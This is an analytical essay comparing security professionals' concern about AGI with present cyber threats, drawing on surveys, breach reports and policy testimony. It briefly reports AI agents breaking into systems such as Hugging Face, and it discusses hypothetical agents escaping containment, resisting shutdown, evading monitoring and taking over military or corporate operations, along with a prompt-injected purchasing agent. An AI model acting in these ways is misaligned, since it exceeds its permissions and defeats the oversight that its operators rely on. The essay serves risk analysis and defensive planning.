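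The ranking of threats is probably a better guide to priorities. When asked for the top three AI threats to US national security, 72% of respondents included deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI and security flaws in AI systems came next, at 39% each. So even in a group that takes loss of control seriously, more people worry about what others will do with AI. A few respondents rejected the framing. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy." Yet only 10% of respondents wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies say they are building.

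These percentages do not represent security professionals in general. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Every respondent was based in the US, and 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Max Tegmark co-founded, supported the work. The two organisations said in their announcement, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, that "AI is advancing faster than our ability to govern it". People who rejected that view had little reason to spend most of an hour on the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably over-represent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

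The survey's timing may have pushed the answers the other way. It opened shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the year's best-known example of losing control of AI.

### What the cyber specialists added

Forty-two of the 111 participants chose to answer further questions on cybersecurity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% of all participants, about 18 people, who listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise. In a group this small, one changed answer moves a result by more than two percentage points.

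Their worries were much like those at RSAC. Of the respondents, 52% rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws a critical risk, while 23% said the same of novel attack techniques. Attacks too fast for defenders to answer were among the top three challenges for 70% of respondents, and 68% included the lower skill that attackers would need. AI would favour attackers according to 57%, although 81% also expected it to improve every defensive capability on the list. One respondent expected AI to be very good at finding the gaps most organisations already have, but did not think it would "break security". Others thought water utilities, rural power companies and town governments were in the most danger because they have the fewest people to close those gaps.

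The institute also asked this group how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought regaining control might be impossible. The most common answer, chosen by 48%, was that it "depends entirely on implementation".

That answer is close to a position, though it sounds evasive. Someone who chooses it thinks that control depends on how people build and run a system, which Hartman and Yudkowsky could both accept. But the question didn't specify how capable the system was, and the two would probably disagree about a system more capable than its operators.

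### What CISOs pick from a list

The survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), produced with the consulting firm Accenture, ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025. It had 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, including 105 chief executives and 316 CISOs, who were the largest group of executives. The Forum does not explain in its description of the method how it recruited the respondents.

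When asked "Which cyber risks concern you most for your organization?", CISOs ranked ransomware first, supply chain disruption second and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities third. The first two held the same places a year earlier. Chief executives ranked fraud and phishing first and "AI vulnerabilities" second.

Respondents could choose from only seven risks, so their answers don't show that the people who know most about security worry least about AI. The seven included insider threats and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops working. A CISO worried about AI agents escaping human control would have had to choose "AI vulnerabilities", the same answer as a CISO worried about a chatbot leaking data.

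The words "for your organization" also matter. Ransomware can ruin one hospital and leave the next untouched, so it is a problem for that hospital in particular. An AI takeover would affect everyone, so a CISO could reasonably leave it out of an answer about the hospital while still thinking about it. The institute asked national security staff about the whole country, which it is their job to consider.

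In a separate question, respondents named the cybersecurity issue related to generative AI that concerned them most. Data leaks through AI tools came first at 34%, up from 22% a year before, while the share naming attackers' growing abilities fell from 47% to 29%. A few weeks after the survey closed, Anthropic disclosed the largely automated attack by a group linked to China, and Mythos Preview followed in April. These events make the Forum's figures a poor guide to what executives think now, though the figures are still a good record of their views in September 2025.

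The World Economic Forum also found that 87% of respondents said the risk from AI vulnerabilities had increased over the past year, the highest figure for any risk on the list. The Forum calls this the "fastest-growing" cyber risk, but respondents could answer only that each risk had increased, decreased or stayed the same, so the survey didn't measure how fast any risk was growing. The result doesn't contradict the CISOs' ranking, because a risk can be growing and still be smaller than ransomware.

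AI ranks first when the question is worded differently. The World Economic Forum's *Preparedness paradox* describes a poll of 500 chief executives and CISOs in the US and UK, commissioned by the insurer AXIS. AI-driven attacks were the most common answer when respondents were asked about "emerging" threats, at 25%. The word "emerging" encourages people to name something new, just as "concern you most" encourages them to name a recent problem. Only 20% of the CISOs were confident that AI would strengthen their defences, compared with 30% of the chief executives.

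Corporate security leaders' worries about AI have grown quickly, even without AGI among them. *SoftBank, Mastercard, and Anthropic cyber chiefs sound alarms on AI phishing* (Goldman, 2024) reports on a survey of more than 100 security leaders by the venture capital firm Team8, at a retreat it organised in July 2024. Many of them had hoped a year earlier that generative AI was a fad. In the survey, three-quarters said that fighting AI-written phishing had become an uphill battle, and over half called deepfakes an increasingly common threat.

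Jason Clinton, Anthropic's CISO, told Goldman that the others at the retreat had not fully absorbed how predictably AI models improve as developers add computing power. He said a security strategy that considered only existing models would fall behind. Clinton's employer sold AI models, but he was right about this. The phishing and deepfakes of 2024 were a poor guide to the bug-finding systems that Stamos described less than two years later.

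### How AI researchers compare

National security practitioners look less or more worried than the AI researchers in the survey Alexander cited, depending on which answers are compared. Over half of the researchers put the chance of a disaster for humanity at 10% or more. Only 26% of the practitioners saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe killing over 10 million people by 2050, but 87% saw at least a 10% chance of a loss of control within ten years. The results can't be compared directly because the researchers answered a single question that covered both death and disempowerment.

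Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents expect AGI at around the same time as professional forecasters do. But one of the two forecasts they cite is for a "weakly general" AI system, which is easier to achieve than human-level intelligence in all domains.

CISOs can't be placed on this scale, because the Forum did not ask them for probabilities or dates, and its lists of risks gave them no way to mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The rankings are therefore not evidence that working defenders dismiss AGI, or that they secretly agree with the retired generals. The people who decide what most organisations spend on security would give the Forum the same answers whether they think AGI is a fantasy or expect it in 2032 and see nothing useful to do about it.

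### Who pays for the questions

Sponsors affect surveys mostly through the questions they ask. Google Cloud commissioned *The State of AI and Security Survey Report* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which collected 2,486 responses in November 2023. One key finding was that 63% of security professionals believed AI has the potential to improve security. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI defences, in which 96% of more than 1,500 security leaders agreed that AI makes defenders faster. Bromiley (2026), who works for Prophet Security, wrote *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* for the SANS Institute, where Lee works.

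Some of the apparent difference between corporate and national security opinion comes from who sponsored the surveys. A company that sells phishing filters has good reason to ask about phishing but none to ask about superintelligence, because it has no product to sell against it. The Future of Life Institute has the opposite interest, and the survey it supported asked about superintelligence, catastrophe and extinction. The sponsors' interests don't make the answers false, and defenders probably do find AI useful.

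### Worry and money

The most recent budget figures come from *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026), published in October, which surveyed 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The survey was done for a16z, a venture capital firm that backs AI and security companies and so gains when CISOs spend more. It found that 87% of the CISOs expected their spending to rise in 2027, mainly because of AI-enabled attacks and the risks of their own companies' AI systems. Nearly half expected to hire more security staff, and only 4% expected to cut staff.

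The seven most popular projects for 2027 all involved AI. The CISOs recalled that their top priorities a year earlier had been vulnerability management and the software that collects and searches security logs. The change may be smaller than it looks, because vendors have added AI to many existing products, and a CISO who buys a log-searching tool in 2027 may well be buying an "AI" tool. The spending also doesn't amount to preparation for AGI. The project with the most first-place votes was automating the work of the security operations centre, the team that watches for intrusions and answers alerts, which a CISO could want for reasons unrelated to AGI.

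In the World Economic Forum survey, 87% of respondents said AI vulnerabilities were increasing. The share of organisations that check the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% to 64% in a year, but 29% still had no such process.

Security professionals can worry about a threat without spending more on it. Some 66% of respondents to the Forum's survey said their organisation had changed its cybersecurity strategy because of geopolitical volatility, but only 21% said it had increased the security budget for that reason, and 9% reported a cut. Hostile states have a long, well-documented record of attacks. If that danger raised budgets at only about a fifth of organisations, a CISO who selects "AGI" as a concern in a future survey may not have spent anything on it.

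## What is the case for putting present threats first?

Most organisations put present threats first, at least partly because ransomware, unlike AGI, already disrupts their work. Defenders of this practice give five main arguments, not all of which depend on AGI being far away.

### The same old holes

At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington in September 2026, Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, said that "the same things that would have prevented the attacks of yesterday" would stop attacks over the next 18 months, according to Geller's *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (2026). He also saw criminals and states using AI more and more, and did not think this use had peaked, as Starks reported in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (2026). But when the FBI investigates a break-in, even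 one involving AI, it keeps finding that the victim had neglected a basic precaution. The bureau promotes ten such measures, including multi-factor login.

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, told the summit that AI's ability to find flaws "hasn't created a new set of problems", according to Starks's *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (2026). In his view, AI has exposed weaknesses that organisations had left alone for decades because they underfunded basic security and gave it too low a priority. Nick Andersen, the director of CISA, also blamed neglect of basic security.

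Two annual reports on break-ins mostly support them. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, with data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* draws on the company's own investigations in 2025. Their categories differ slightly, but they agree closely on how attackers got in:

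| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |

Software flaws overtook stolen credentials in Verizon's data for the first time in 19 years. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes this more to slow patching than to AI. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that CISA lists as under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and partly fixed another 58%. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

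Verizon found that the median attacker used AI for help with 15 known techniques. Most of the AI-assisted malware did what existing malware already did, and less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted cases involved rare techniques. Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, wrote when introducing *M-Trends 2026* that the company did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

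But these figures describe 2025, and the basics have become harder since then. Verizon's data end that autumn, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Verizon said in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that AI was cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. A defender who takes 43 days to install a fix could therefore be exposed for weeks. Colleen Ferranti, Bilnoski's colleague at the FBI, told the Billington audience that quarterly patching was no longer enough and that organisations had to patch continuously.

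Patching also can't help before a patch exists. Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit flaws, on average, an estimated seven days before the maker releases a fix. One of the flaws Mandiant saw most often was in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform. At least four groups probably exploited it before SAP's patch in April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards. Prompt patching would have stopped the later six, but companies needed segmentation and monitoring to defend against the earlier groups. Those measures are also basics, but they usually take longer to install.

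The reports are also limited as evidence about damage because they count break-ins, not losses. Simple attacks can be the most common without causing most of the damage, since a single attack like NotPetya does more damage than a great many small break-ins.

### Nobody to put in the threat model

The attack path that Greg Notch and other sceptics ask for would also give a security team something to test. A hospital can hire testers to try a stolen password on its login page and time how long it takes anyone to notice. If nobody notices for a week, the hospital can buy better monitoring and run the test again. It can't test its defences against a superintelligence, so its security team wouldn't know whether a control it bought for AGI works, or when it has bought enough.

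Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, thinks the problem with arguments about AGI is partly logical. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), he argues that definitions of AGI are "all over the map" and that predictions about it contradict each other. His example is a book by Henry Kissinger and three co-authors, which predicts both that AI will leave leaders unable to trust their most solid intelligence and that it will let machines kill with little uncertainty.

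A scenario that gives an AI system whatever ability the plot needs can justify any purchase, just as a contradiction can prove any statement in logic. If P and not-P are both true, then "P or Q" is true because P is true, whatever Q is. But P is also false, so Q must be true. Q could be "this company should buy a new firewall".

The logic is sound, but Lindsay applies it too broadly. Someone can say that AI might help intelligence agencies or might blind them without contradicting themselves, because they are only expressing uncertainty. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, but by AGI he means a single system that exceeds people in all cognitive areas, and few of the attacks that defenders worry about would require such a system.

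A defender can avoid much of the problem by modelling an attacker's abilities instead of its identity. The threat model might describe an intruder who has an unpublished exploit for the company's remote-access software, works all night and tries every server at once. Testers can imitate much of this, and Kutscher says Mandiant's testers already use AI techniques such as prompt injection against clients. Real cases are also accumulating. Starks noted that in the week of the Billington summit, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident in which one of its models had broken into others' systems.

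Even an AI takeover can be described specifically enough to analyse. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), Jake Steckler, a former US military company commander, separates three ways AI might defeat an army: seizing its weapons, building its own, or getting commanders to stand down. He examines the obstacles to each and concludes that success is unlikely. That conclusion favours the sceptics, but his analysis undermines their claim that nobody can analyse such a threat. The claim does hold for warnings about an opponent with unlimited powers.

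### The price of a false alarm

A CISO who spends a board meeting on AGI may find it harder to get money for backups at the next one, particularly if nothing has happened in between. Officials have the same problem with ministers and legislators. Lindsay writes that talk of cyber threats often exaggerates catastrophic warfare and neglects espionage, which is duller and far more common. Steckler expects policymakers and national security professionals to dismiss dramatic takeover scenarios, and worries that such stories will set back work on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was among the critics of Amodei's botnet warning.

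There is little evidence that CISOs lose credibility by raising AGI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. But most of these researchers work for advocacy groups with an interest in better messaging, and their claims concern the public rather than company boards. A warning can also fail to move people without making them distrust the speaker. This work doesn't address whether CISOs who raise AGI get less money afterwards.

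Risk management also supports raising unlikely dangers, because even a small chance of a large enough loss deserves attention. Companies insure warehouses against fire for this reason, and the absence of a fire so far doesn't make the warning a false alarm. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was doing harm today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls this dismissive and says there is no reason not to care about both.

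By the usual formula, a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million is a risk of $1 million a year, five times the ransomware risk in the earlier example. But the insurer bases its probability on data from thousands of fires, and a CISO who tells the board that the AGI probability is 1% has no comparable data. If the true probability is 0.01%, the risk is $10,000 a year. The calculation justifies a discussion and perhaps some planning, but it would be a weak basis for a large purchase.

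Saying too little can also damage credibility. Andersen told the Billington audience that without serious and rapid changes, they would have to explain to family and friends how they "knew the worst that could happen" and had not done enough. He was arguing for fundamentals, but his language was alarming. His warning was still easier to act on than most warnings about AGI, because the audience knew which work he wanted done.

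People can at least check a warning that has a date. Amodei said a takeover of the internet "might" happen in six to twelve months, so his critics will be better able to assess his judgement by September 2027, although the absence of a takeover would not strictly prove him wrong.

### Repairs that work twice

Steckler also argues that poorly controlled AI, particularly in military use, is already dangerous, even without an AI takeover. He advises people in AI safety to concentrate on these imminent risks because many of the solutions would also reduce catastrophic risks, and officials would be easier to persuade.

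Suppose a company limits which files its AI purchasing agent can open and requires a person to approve any payment above $5,000. If a criminal hijacks the agent with instructions hidden in an invoice, these controls limit the damage. They would also contain a more capable agent that started pursuing its own aims. Measures that are worthwhile whether or not AGI arrives are called no-regret measures, and defenders can adopt them without agreeing on when it might arrive.

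*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems, even without AGI, can magnify other dangers to humanity through their effects on society and politics, which is another reason to deal with present harms. Similarly, a company's security team that spends every week cleaning up after ransomware may have nobody free to investigate an AI agent behaving strangely.

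The overlap is partial, and Steckler claims only that "many" solutions serve both purposes. An AI developer that wants to keep its model's weights from a foreign intelligence service needs far stronger protection than one worried about ordinary criminals. If it buys only the protection that present crime justifies, it will probably have too little to keep out an intelligence service.

Some fixes could also stop working as models improve. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, agrees with Steckler that measures against one kind of harm mostly either help with the other or don't affect it, but notes that some short-term solutions wouldn't scale. Monitoring that catches a clumsy agent may miss one that understands the monitoring. A commenter on the post doubts that people can make advanced AI safe "one bite at a time".

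Steckler quotes a scenario from Ajeya Cotra in which an AI company hands more of its work to AI agents, and a group of rogue agents could come to control its operations and the development of its future models. Governments and armies might by then depend on those models. If Cotra is right, the most important controls are inside a few AI companies, and better patching at hospitals would do little to help.

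Steckler thinks there would be time to notice, because armies change slowly. For example, the US military used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. This argument is good for weapons, which somebody has to build, deliver and switch on, but much weaker for computer networks, because an AI agent that breaks into a company uses equipment already in place.

### Slow institutions and fast attackers

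In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that changes in people and organisations, more than in the models, will determine how quickly AI affects the world. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, extra money should do more good there than in areas that are already well funded.

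Narayanan and Kapoor found in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes can kill people. The medical records company Epic, for example, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Institutions that have had such experiences are right to adopt new tools slowly.

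Choosing between resilience and stronger measures also means choosing which mistake to risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes the drawbacks of drastic steps, such as restricting which models companies can release, and proposes ways to improve resilience without them. It also concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. In a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

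For a hospital, resilience means being able to treat patients while the computers are down and then get the records back. This takes more work than it used to because ransomware gangs now attack the backups and login systems that victims need for recovery. Kutscher recommends separating backups from the organisation's main login system and keeping them on storage that nobody can alter. Those precautions would help against ransomware gangs this year and would also help against a runaway AI agent later.

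The weak point in the argument about pace is that attackers don't adopt technology the way hospitals do. A ransomware gang has no regulator or procurement committee, and it can tolerate failure. A sepsis tool that misses two cases in three is worse than useless to a doctor, but a hacking tool with the same failure rate is excellent if each attempt is cheap. Slow adoption protects a hospital from its own mistakes with AI while giving criminals a head start. AI can also harm organizations that haven't adopted it. Hugging Face, for example, was not running the agents that broke into it.

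This doesn't count against resilience, which people worried about very advanced AI also recommend. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposes it for systems that approach and exceed human abilities, and includes loss of control to AI among the dangers. Resilience is a good response to nearly everything on a hospital's list, but because it depends on somebody still being able to recover, it is poorly suited to the worst outcomes that AI safety researchers describe.

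### Does talk of AGI crowd out present harm?

Many people who want to put present threats first also believe that talk of distant AI danger draws attention away from those threats. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this claim into two steps: the talk increases hype and investment in AI, and this distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Both steps are doubtful, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment would not necessarily make people less attentive to harm.

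Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

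Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

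The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and they thought immediate harm was more likely.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Its published p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely,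 but a small one remains possible.

Narayanan once made the distraction argument, but when the results came out he said he had been wrong, according to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among groups that lobby on policy, and did not think the evidence supported either. He later co-wrote the November essay on resilience, so its case evidently doesn't depend on the distraction claim.

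The LessWrong post calls the experiments "rather definitive", which is fair for public opinion but not for institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

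Security budgets differ from survey answers because they require trade-offs. A participant could give both kinds of harm a higher score, but a CISO with one unfilled post can hire either a patching engineer or somebody to plan for AGI. The participants were also members of the public who read five headlines once, whereas a CISO may hear the same warnings for years from vendors, consultants and the board. The immediate harms that most worried the participants were also ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which security teams don't handle.

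Still, there is little sign that concern about AGI has diverted money from basic security. Cairncross described decades of neglect, most of which came before anybody in corporate security was talking about AGI. The share of critical flaws that organisations fully fixed fell in 2025, when they had more flaws to fix and CISOs ranked ransomware first. Present-day AI is a likelier distraction. All seven of the most popular projects for 2027 in the a16z survey of CISOs involved AI, and the Billington speakers warned about AI in general rather than AGI in particular.

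### What faster progress would change

A rapid rise in AI capability would most weaken the argument from breach reports. These reports come out months after the events they describe, so the faster attackers change, the less a report applies to the year in which people read it. Bilnoski's prediction, which runs to about March 2028, will look much worse if investigators start finding many victims who were breached despite patching promptly, using multi-factor login and segmenting their networks. More attacks alone would not refute it, and attackers currently exploit only a small share of known flaws.

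Faster progress would also weaken the complaint that there is no attacker to model, because more capable agents would presumably cause more incidents, and defenders could study the method and target of each. The complaint would still apply to superintelligence, since incidents involving weaker systems may reveal little about a stronger one.

Steckler's argument would be somewhat weaker, because today's remedies would probably overlap less with future ones. Limits on what an agent can open would stay useful longer than monitoring that depends on the agent being careless. His advice about persuading officials would not change.

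Better models would not make hospitals buy, test and install technology any faster, so Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would still be right that defenders adopt it slowly. But the gap between defenders and attackers would widen, which makes slow adoption a reason to start early. Resilience would become more valuable, at least against attacks that people can recover from.

The argument about credibility doesn't depend on how capable AI is. A board that has heard two false alarms will be slow to believe a third warning, even if it is correct, and rapid progress would leave less time to regain the board's trust.

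## What is the case for preparing for AGI now?

The case for preparing now is that AGI could arrive before today's defences are ready, and that much of the preparation is either cheap or so slow that it has to start early. This case doesn't depend on knowing when AGI will arrive, and some of the people who make it admit that they don't know.

### Plausible is enough to plan

Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at the US research organisation RAND, testified to the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee on 25 March 2025. In his written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he argued that national security officials should plan for AGI because its emergence is "plausible" and its consequences would be profound. He asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million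 programmers from the top 1% of their profession on demand.

Mitre gave no probability, but a modest plan doesn't need a precise one. Suppose a half-day exercise costs a company $4,000 in staff time and would save it $2 million in an AI emergency. The exercise is worth running if the chance of that emergency is above 0.2%. A CISO who puts the chance between 1% and 30% can therefore justify the exercise without a more precise estimate.

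But the same arithmetic would justify an exercise for almost any disaster that someone can describe, including solar storms, which are also plausible. The $2 million is also a guess, since rehearsing for an emergency that nobody understands might save nothing. The plausibility of AGI is enough to justify an afternoon of a security team's time. Justifying more would require evidence that AGI is likelier than other plausible disasters, or that preparing for it would also help with them.

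### What a defender can do with Mitre's five problems

Mitre's five problems concern nations, and he offered them as a checklist for the next US defence strategy. But an ordinary security team can act on three of them.

A "wonder weapon" would be an AI capability so good at finding and exploiting flaws that its owner could use a single cyberattack to disable an enemy's means of striking back. Deterring such an attack is a job for governments, but a power company can practise running its substations by hand, which would also help after a more ordinary attack.

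AGI might also be a "malicious mentor" that explains to amateurs, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons, including malware. This is the easiest problem to add to a threat model. A hospital that had worried only about a vandal flooding its appointments website would have to assume that the same vandal could carry out a ransomware attack. The controls would stay the same, but the hospital could no longer justify leaving a weakness unfixed on the grounds that only an expert could exploit it.

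Mitre's "artificial entities" are AGI systems that act independently, perhaps after they "break out of the box" and spread across networks. In the extreme case, they would resist being turned off. OpenAI's agents caused a small and recoverable version of the same problem when they broke into Hugging Face sixteen months after the hearing. During questions, Mitre asked whether military AI systems had kill switches and whether operators could cut a model off from particular applications. A company can test whether it can cut off the agents it already runs by revoking an agent's passwords and timing how long the agent takes to stop.

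The remaining problems are "systemic shifts" in military power and the "instability" that a race to AGI could cause. A hospital can't do much about either, but a data centre that trains frontier models could become a target. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warns in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) of rivals sabotaging training runs and assassinating leading AI scientists.

Mitre's advice was less detailed than his diagnosis. Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing, asked how the country could keep developing AI without losing sight of the dangers. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), Mitre recommended that the government understand the current technology, experiment with military uses, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese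 lead. That advice is reasonable for a defence department, but it doesn't cover what a CISO should change.

The other two witnesses, from Scale AI and Cohere, which both sell AI to governments, wanted the Pentagon to adopt existing AI faster. Mitre agreed, but said the department's main gap was in anticipating what AI might do in the next "2, 3, 4, 5 years, I don't know", a timeline that is hard to budget for.

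### Slow defences, fast models

Beall argues that power grids, financial networks and communication systems were built to withstand threats that move at human speed, and that the country must urgently rebuild them for defence at machine speed. An analyst who reads an overnight alert at nine in the morning can still stop an intruder who needs a week to reach the payroll database, but is too late to stop one who needs only two hours.

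Beall thought there were "perhaps" three years, or 1,000 days, to prepare. If the count starts at the end of May 2025, it ends in late February 2028. The fifteen months that remain are not enough time to rebuild a national power grid.

Legislation is slow too. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that during the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for AI that would be more capable than most definitions of AGI require.

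For example, the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the method isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028, while AI companies release new frontier models many times a year. Some of the systems will probably have changed before anyone assesses them.

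The best objection is that people who prepare early may prepare for the wrong thing, and Amodei gives evidence for it. In a footnote about Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, he writes that a fixed list of requirements for future models can easily lead to 95% of the compliance effort going to items that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. That was why Anthropic, which already expected very powerful AI, supported transparency laws in 2025 rather than stricter rules.

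Security teams have the same problem. CISOs writing AI policies in 2023 worried about employees pasting source code into ChatGPT. A detailed plan from that year would have included little about AI agents with their own passwords.

Because some defences take years to build, there is a strong case for starting now on those that don't depend on guessing the attack, such as segmenting an old network or training people. The case is weak for specialised products. A team also has to compare how long a defence takes to build with forecasts of how soon it might be needed.

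### Secure the AI before it improves

In *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world*, an October 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, Walden, Chua and Song argue that AGI will be a target as well as a threat. As organisations build it into their infrastructure, attackers will have more opportunities to compromise it. They therefore want organisations to start securing AI systems, including their data, models, applications and the computers they run on, before AGI is fully developed.

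One reason to prepare for AGI early is that an AI agent's permissions become harder to restrict as people come to depend on it. Suppose a shipping company gives an agent access to its email and its suppliers' accounts in 2026, when the model behind the agent can barely rebook a container. Two years later, the developer replaces that model with a much better one. The shipping company hasn't granted any new access, but a system that might be able to get into payroll now has the old passwords. Restricting the agent would have been easy in 2026, but by 2028 ten departments may depend on it, and each will have a reason to oppose cutting the agent's access.

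Restricting over-privileged agents is worthwhile whether or not AGI arrives, so sceptics can call it ordinary AI security, and the two camps can agree on this argument most easily. But the prospect of AGI is a reason to make the limits stricter, since a future agent may find a loophole that today's agent misses.

The article also shows how general this kind of advice can be. It says cybersecurity professionals need a good understanding of the technical aspects of AGI, but also describes AGI as "more of a moving target than a settled definition". It is hard to see how a security engineer could study the technical details of a system that nobody has built or agreed how to define. Much of the rest calls for standards, cooperation and coordinated action. The main exception is the guidelines from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, where Chua is deputy chief executive. They cover securing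 AI systems throughout their life, and a company can apply them.

Walden and colleagues wrote that AI systems were often better at defensive tasks such as patching than at developing exploits. That comforting claim needs checking against newer models such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced six months after the article.

Congress has been more specific in the fiscal 2026 act, which requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI systems that covers insider threats, tampering and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from). The Pentagon must then apply the framework's practices to contractors that develop or host AI. According to Lawfare, another section directs the NSA's AI Security Center to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

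The Pentagon's leaders may not be keen on measures that slow them down. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January memo in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The same act tells the department to weigh the benefits of security against the cost of slower development, so how strict the framework is will depend on how officials weigh the two.

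### Will there be more surprises like Mythos?

In his June essay, Amodei treats Mythos Preview as a sign of what is coming. He writes that four years earlier, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He also relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become predictably more capable as developers add computing power. If the pattern holds for another year or two, he expects the country of geniuses to arrive. He thinks serious biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones, and that risks from AI acting on its own may come shortly after.

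The argument for preparing now is stronger than it was in 2023, because people who judged AI by what it could do at the time have repeatedly underestimated how much it would improve.

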